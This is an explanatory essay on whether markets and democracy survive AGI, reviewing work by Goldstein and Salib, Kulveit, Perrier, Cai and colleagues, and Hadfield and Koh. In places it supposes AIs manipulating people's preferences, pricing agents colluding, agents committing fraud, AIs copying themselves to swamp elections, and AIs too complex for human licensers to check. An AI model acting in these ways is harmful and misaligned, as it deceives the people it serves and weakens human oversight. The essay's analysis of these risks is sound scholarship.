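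The paper compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who predicted a crisis based on real trends in early industry, such as downward pressure on wages and growing concentrations of wealth. Wages are now far higher than in his day, partly because voters built welfare states. But industry still needed workers, and workers could strike. AGI may remove both advantages. Most of the paper uses a better method than this comparison and examines whether AGI would undermine the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy.

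In this future, both people and AIs are citizens and customers. Markets and elections could therefore continue, as Goldstein and Salib hope, while humans become a minority of citizens and customers.

### Prices as a source of information

When a flood closes a copper mine, the price of copper rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing about the flood. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge that prices combine.

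Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI planner, though it might handle far more data than the Soviet one did, would still have to get the data out of people's heads. Our retired teacher may not know what a quiet street is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, there is no fact about what she would pay until she chooses.

AGI might weaken this argument by reading people's preferences directly, a possibility mentioned in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*. Prices also reflect only the wants of buyers who have money. If AIs did most of the buying, prices would mainly reflect what AIs want.

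### What the welfare theorems promise

The two welfare theorems of economics describe what markets can achieve under ideal conditions. The first is that a competitive market reaches a *Pareto efficient* outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second is that a government can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

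An efficient division isn't necessarily fair. Suppose an AI has 99 solar panels and the teacher has one, and each always wants more. That division is efficient, because she can gain a panel only if the AI loses one. An equal division is also efficient, and a government that prefers it can transfer 49 panels to her and leave prices alone.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a perfect AI planner could not make everyone better off than an ideal market does. At best, it could reach the same result at a lower cost. Their case for markets therefore depends on how far real markets would fall short of the ideal, and they examine four possible failures.

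### Four ways markets could fail

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that ownership will become permanently concentrated because whoever reaches the resources of space first will keep them. Goldstein and Salib answer that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early leads, but neither dominates its industry today. They argue that owners sell resources to those who can use them better, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if these go to whoever arrives first, over common ownership of space or tiny equal shares.

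This is a better answer to monopoly than to inequality. The first owner of an asteroid may sell it to someone who uses it better, but she keeps the proceeds. Breaking up Standard Oil also required a government stronger than the company.

The second failure is *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Goldstein and Salib expect most of the harms to stay local, while useful discoveries can benefit everyone. If a population grows from one billion to ten billion, each member's share of the cost of a $1 billion discovery falls from $1 to 10 cents. AI could also measure harm more precisely, so governments could set more accurate pollution taxes. But governments would still have to be willing to tax the harm, and AI voters might not mind pollution that hurts only living things.

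The third is *transaction costs*, the trouble and expense of making a deal. Suppose noise from a data centre does the teacher $2,000 of harm a year, and quieter fans would cost $500 a year. If she has a right to quiet, the owner will fit the fans. If the owner has a right to make noise, the teacher can pay for them. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the fans get fitted either way when bargaining costs nothing. AI agents could bring bargaining closer to that ideal by negotiating, checking quality and detecting fraud cheaply. But the starting rights still determine who pays, and if the owner has the right to make noise, a teacher who can't spare $500 a year won't get the fans.

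The last failure is *discounting*. People who expect to die within decades invest too little in the far future. Someone who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about it. Goldstein and Salib admit that such a person might invest only in private assets, but they expect some support for research too, because faster growth would benefit long-lived investors. If those investors are AIs, however, the future they fund may suit AIs better than people.

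Trade might also end. If two owners each want as much of the universe as possible, value every part equally and don't mind waiting, neither can gain by swapping one part for another. Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still specialise. One might develop better engines while the other learned to build computers from less material, and both could then do more with what they had. People could take part in such trade only if they had something to contribute.

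### What the models take for granted

Jan Kulveit thinks most economic models of the world after AGI rest on mistaken assumptions so familiar that economists rarely state them. Three of these assumptions matter most here.

The case for liberal institutions assumes, among other things, that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what she wants by persuading her or just showing her something new. The law protects children from some of this influence because adults could easily exploit them. Adults might need similar protection from such AIs.

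Models of markets also assume that one can count the participants, but AIs might copy themselves, split or merge. The same models assume that somebody enforces property rights. Many of these rights are entries in a database that a state or company runs, and Kulveit points out that communist and colonial governments often ignored such records.

He illustrates the danger with a prediction that depends on ten assumptions. If each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent and all necessary, but many predictions do not need every assumption to hold. For instance, labour's share of income could fall whether or not people's preferences are stable.

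His point about preferences is the most serious one for Goldstein and Salib, because they judge markets by how well people get what they choose. They even suggest that society could become stuck with bad values and still do well by this measure. If AIs can change what people choose, customer satisfaction is no longer good evidence that a market is serving people.

Kulveit adds that once the law has to protect people's minds from manipulation, we can no longer start from classical liberal assumptions. But liberal countries already restrict gambling and addictive drugs without giving up markets. They would need stronger rules of this kind, and voters would have to recognize the manipulation clearly enough to ask for them.

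### Conditions for the theorems to hold

A paper from April 2026 turns similar worries into exact conditions. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, proves a version of the first welfare theorem for an economy in which AIs may be tools, act for other people or have welfare of their own. Besides the technical requirement that everyone always wants a little more of something, it assumes that:

- Everyone knows before trading starts whose welfare counts.
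- Every right that matters to someone's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- An AI that acts for a person wants what she wants, or some charge or penalty corrects the difference.
- Nobody can change another's beliefs or desires without paying for it or facing regulation.
- Buyers can find out what they are getting and who is liable for it.
- Nobody is large enough to influence prices.

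The first condition matters because an outcome that is efficient when only humans count may not be when some AIs count too. Pricing agents have already broken the last condition, an old assumption, by colluding.

Perrier also shows that a person using an imperfect shopping agent can lose at most twice the agent's largest scoring error. Suppose the teacher values one piano at 20 and another at 12, but her agent scores them 15 and 17. The agent buys the second piano, and she loses 8. Because neither score is off by more than 5, her loss can't exceed 10. Small errors therefore do limited damage, as long as nobody has influenced the agent to make large ones.

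If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome. The market may still do better than any available alternative, so Perrier's result is more useful for finding what needs repair than for rejecting markets.

The second theorem supports the hope that governments can let AIs produce as much as possible and then share out the proceeds, but it needs more assumptions than the first. Perrier (2026), in another paper titled *Post-AGI Economies*, lists what the standard proof requires when some AIs are too capable for institutions to check reliably.

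Some rights have no cash equivalent. If no sum would compensate the teacher for losing her vote, the government has to protect the vote itself rather than send her more money. The timing of a payment also matters. If she receives $30,000 and an AI companion persuades her to want something quite different before she spends it, the government will have chosen the payment to suit preferences she no longer has.

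Copying creates a similar problem. A government might give $30,000 to each of 1,000 people and 1,000 AIs. If every AI then makes nine copies that also count as citizens, the government must find another $270 million or split each AI's payment ten ways. An AI might also choose by different standards in different settings, which Perrier calls *preference superposition*. The government would then need a rule to decide which standard represents the AI's welfare.

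When these conditions fail, governments can't rely on payments after trading to make outcomes fair. They have to decide on rights, copying and manipulation first. The proof covers only the standard method of combining prices and transfers, so it leaves open whether another method could work.

### When AIs trade only with each other

Markets might work well for AIs without benefiting people. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who pass a fixed amount of money among themselves. Each trader chooses what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and on each other trader's, and never changes those fractions. It cares only about its long-run average benefit.

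Suppose two traders share $100. Each gets 1 unit of benefit from a dollar spent on its own products and 1.5 from a dollar spent on the other's. If both buy only from each other, each has $50 to spend per round and gets 75 units. If one starts buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it eventually holds all the money and gets 100 units per round. Both traders have this incentive, so trade stops. Trade can last only if each trader gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own. Even then, no trade is also a possible equilibrium.

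The paper then considers two powerful AIs and two humans, and assumes that every buyer gets more from a dollar spent on an AI's products than on a human's. The AIs never buy from humans, because they can do better by keeping the money among themselves. Any human who bought from an AI would therefore eventually run out of money. In every equilibrium, AIs and humans trade only within their own group, so the AIs contribute nothing to human welfare.

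This differs from the comparative advantage example, in which a slow human cook could sell meals to a faster AI by lowering her price until the AI gained by buying from her. In Cai and colleagues' model, the benefit a dollar buys from each seller is fixed, so people cannot win customers by charging less. People in the model also have no land or shares to sell, and no government taxes the AIs and gives people some of the money.

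The model is therefore weak evidence that trade between AIs and people would stop, but it shows how people could run out of money by buying from AIs that buy nothing from them. If that trade did stop, it wouldn't have to be a disaster, since the humans in the model keep trading with each other. Real people could do the same only if they kept enough land and energy.

### Five arguments for democracy

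Goldstein and Salib examine five arguments for democracy and think that AGI weakens only the first, which is that many voters together judge better than one. If each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, and they judge independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Voting adds less once AI can predict the effects of policies accurately, and it adds nothing if all 101 voters repeat the advice of one AI.

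The second argument comes from *selectorate theory*, which says that leaders keep power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to stay in office. Suppose a leader has $1 million to spend, either as cash for supporters or on a clean water supply worth $5 to every resident. A dictator who needs 100 supporters can give each of them $10,000, but an elected leader who needs 500,000 could give each only $2, so the water supply wins more support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this incentive to change.

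Third, democracy can make promises believable. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model a conflict in which the poor can threaten revolution only now and then. Suppose a revolution this year would gain the poor 30 a year for ten years, or 300 in all. The rich could offer 100 this year, but the poor know that payments will stop once the danger passes, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can set a tax that brings them 40 a year, or 400 over the decade.

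AGI could remove the threat that made the rich share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might give ordinary citizens dangerous weapons, and that a government's own AIs might want redistribution if they were poor. Neither reply is very reassuring, because rulers who feared those weapons might choose surveillance over redistribution, and poor AIs might demand money for themselves.

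The fourth argument is that elections correct mistakes. Voters can remove a government when things are going badly enough, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more when policies are riskier and a bad ruler could live for centuries. Elections work best against failures that voters notice. If people grow richer every year while their share of wealth and power shrinks, they may see no reason to vote the government out until it is too late.

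Finally, democracy helps groups with different values live together. It gives them ways to compromise, protects minorities and makes people defend their views in public. A world of humans, enhanced humans and many kinds of AI would need this more than ours does. Goldstein and Salib also think these divisions of power make it harder for any one group to impose its values on everyone permanently. Doing so would take an institution with no serious military or economic rival, and they note that no such institution has ever existed.

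### Whether voters could keep their share

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib expect people who lose their wages to vote for redistribution, and most voters would be in that position. The people who receive this money would still be the main customers, so firms would keep making what those people want.

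They also think the comparison with oil states is wrong. Hazem Beblawi's theory of such states applies to income that comes from abroad and takes few citizens to collect. The typical oil state also owns the oil. If citizens own the AIs, the state depends on those citizens for taxes, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

The strength of this reply depends on who owns the AIs. Goldstein and Salib list four possibilities and criticize Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about them.

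| Who owns the AIs | Whom the state depends on for revenue |
|---|---|
| The government owns one dominant AGI | Hardly anyone |
| A few competing companies own them | Those companies and their shareholders |
| Many people own cheap, capable models | A large part of the public |
| The AIs own themselves | The AIs |

The right-hand column follows from their argument about taxes. That argument supports their optimism best when ownership is widespread. Their own earlier proposal to let AIs keep what they earn leads towards the last row, where AIs rather than people could withhold taxes.

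They also have an answer for the case where a single private company owns all the AIs. A majority of voters could tax it heavily, regulate it or seize it, and any leader who wanted to win the next election would have reason to help. This works only if the company can't move its machines to another country and leaders who lose elections leave office.

Today, officials and soldiers can refuse to serve a leader who ignores an election. A podcast interview reported by Forethought discussed how AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI officials and armies would free a ruler from needing human supporters. Selectorate theory then predicts the opposite of what the interviewees hope for, since a ruler who needs almost nobody has little reason to provide clean water. AIs with goals of their own might resist such a ruler, but not necessarily on behalf of voters. This is the weakest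 point in the case for democracy, and it makes control of the police and the army more important than tax design.

### Voters that can be copied

If AIs become citizens and each gets one vote, elections would also go to whoever could afford the most computing power. A company could copy an AI in moments and train it to share the company's politics, while people take about two decades to raise a voter and can't choose how that voter will vote.

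Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and running an AI costs $1 an hour. Someone could run slightly more than 100 million copies for a ten-hour election day for about $1 billion and outvote all the humans. A rule that an AI must have run for a year before it can vote would raise the cost to about $876 billion. But if the price fell to a cent an hour, a year's running would cost less than $9 billion.

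Goldstein and Salib would deny the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, because each would give that person another vote. For AIs with their own goals, they suggest that the law could cap these AIs' combined share of the vote, limit how often they copy themselves, require each copy to differ at random in its political views, or require new AIs to hold basic liberal values.

A cap on AIs' share of the vote limits the damage but still leaves them with great influence if they vote together. If AI votes count for 20% of the total and all go to one side, that side wins with just over 37.5% of the human vote. With a cap of one third, it needs just over 25%. Random variation would help break up such a bloc, but somebody would have to check that the copies differed. An owner would also have reason to claim that an obedient AI had reached its opinions independently.

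Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They expect all sides to accept such rules if buying votes is expensive, the result is uncertain and the contest could destroy what everyone shares. An AI group confident of winning would have less reason to agree, so people would do better to settle the rules before AIs become numerous.

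Forethought nonetheless prefers giving the vote to AIs with their own values over handing all decisions to a superintelligence. Denying all AIs the vote would be simpler and keep government in human hands. But it would be harder to defend if AIs turned out to have welfare that matters morally, and it might give them a reason to oppose the system.

### Identity, records and liability

These rules could work only if somebody could tell one AI from another. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. In the fourth century BC, the Qin state in China imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, men had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts.

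A register of AI agents would let a cheated customer find out whom to sue and let other traders find out whom to avoid. A government could also use it to count voters and benefit claimants. For that, the register would need a rule for copies, because listing each copy as a new agent would again let people buy elections by making more copies.

Someone must also answer for what a registered agent does. In one of two arrangements that Hadfield and Koh describe, the law could make a named person or company responsible for all the actions of each agent that makes contracts. A victim would then have someone to sue, and owners would have reason to choose careful agents. But courts seldom hold people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner who told an agent to make a million dollars might have no idea that it would do so by fraud. Excusing the owner would leave the victim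 with the loss, while holding the owner liable might scare many people away from using agents at all.

The other way is to let the agent sue and be sued in its own name, as Salib and Goldstein propose. It would then need assets that a court could seize. If it had $10,000 and did $1 million of damage, its victims would recover only 1%, so the law would probably have to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. This arrangement also makes the agent an owner, and ownership by AIs could affect human wealth and influence.

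Records of past behaviour help strangers trust each other, but if they are kept for ever, one accidental breach could permanently shut a useful agent out of the market. Buyers might also keep choosing a few old agents with long records and never try better newcomers. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. A swindler could buy a good record and abuse it, but an agent about to be replaced might be less tempted to cheat in its final dealings if it could sell a good record.

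Licences deal with harm that buyers can't detect. Agents that practise law, manage money or run power stations might need special training and tests, as doctors do, and governments could restrict agents to platforms where someone monitors their trades. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether some agents would be too dangerous to admit to markets. A ban would have no effect unless banks, platforms and electricity companies turned such agents away. The licensing office would also have to understand the systems it tested. If they became too complex for its human staff, it would need other AIs to examine them and would have to decide how far to trust those AIs.
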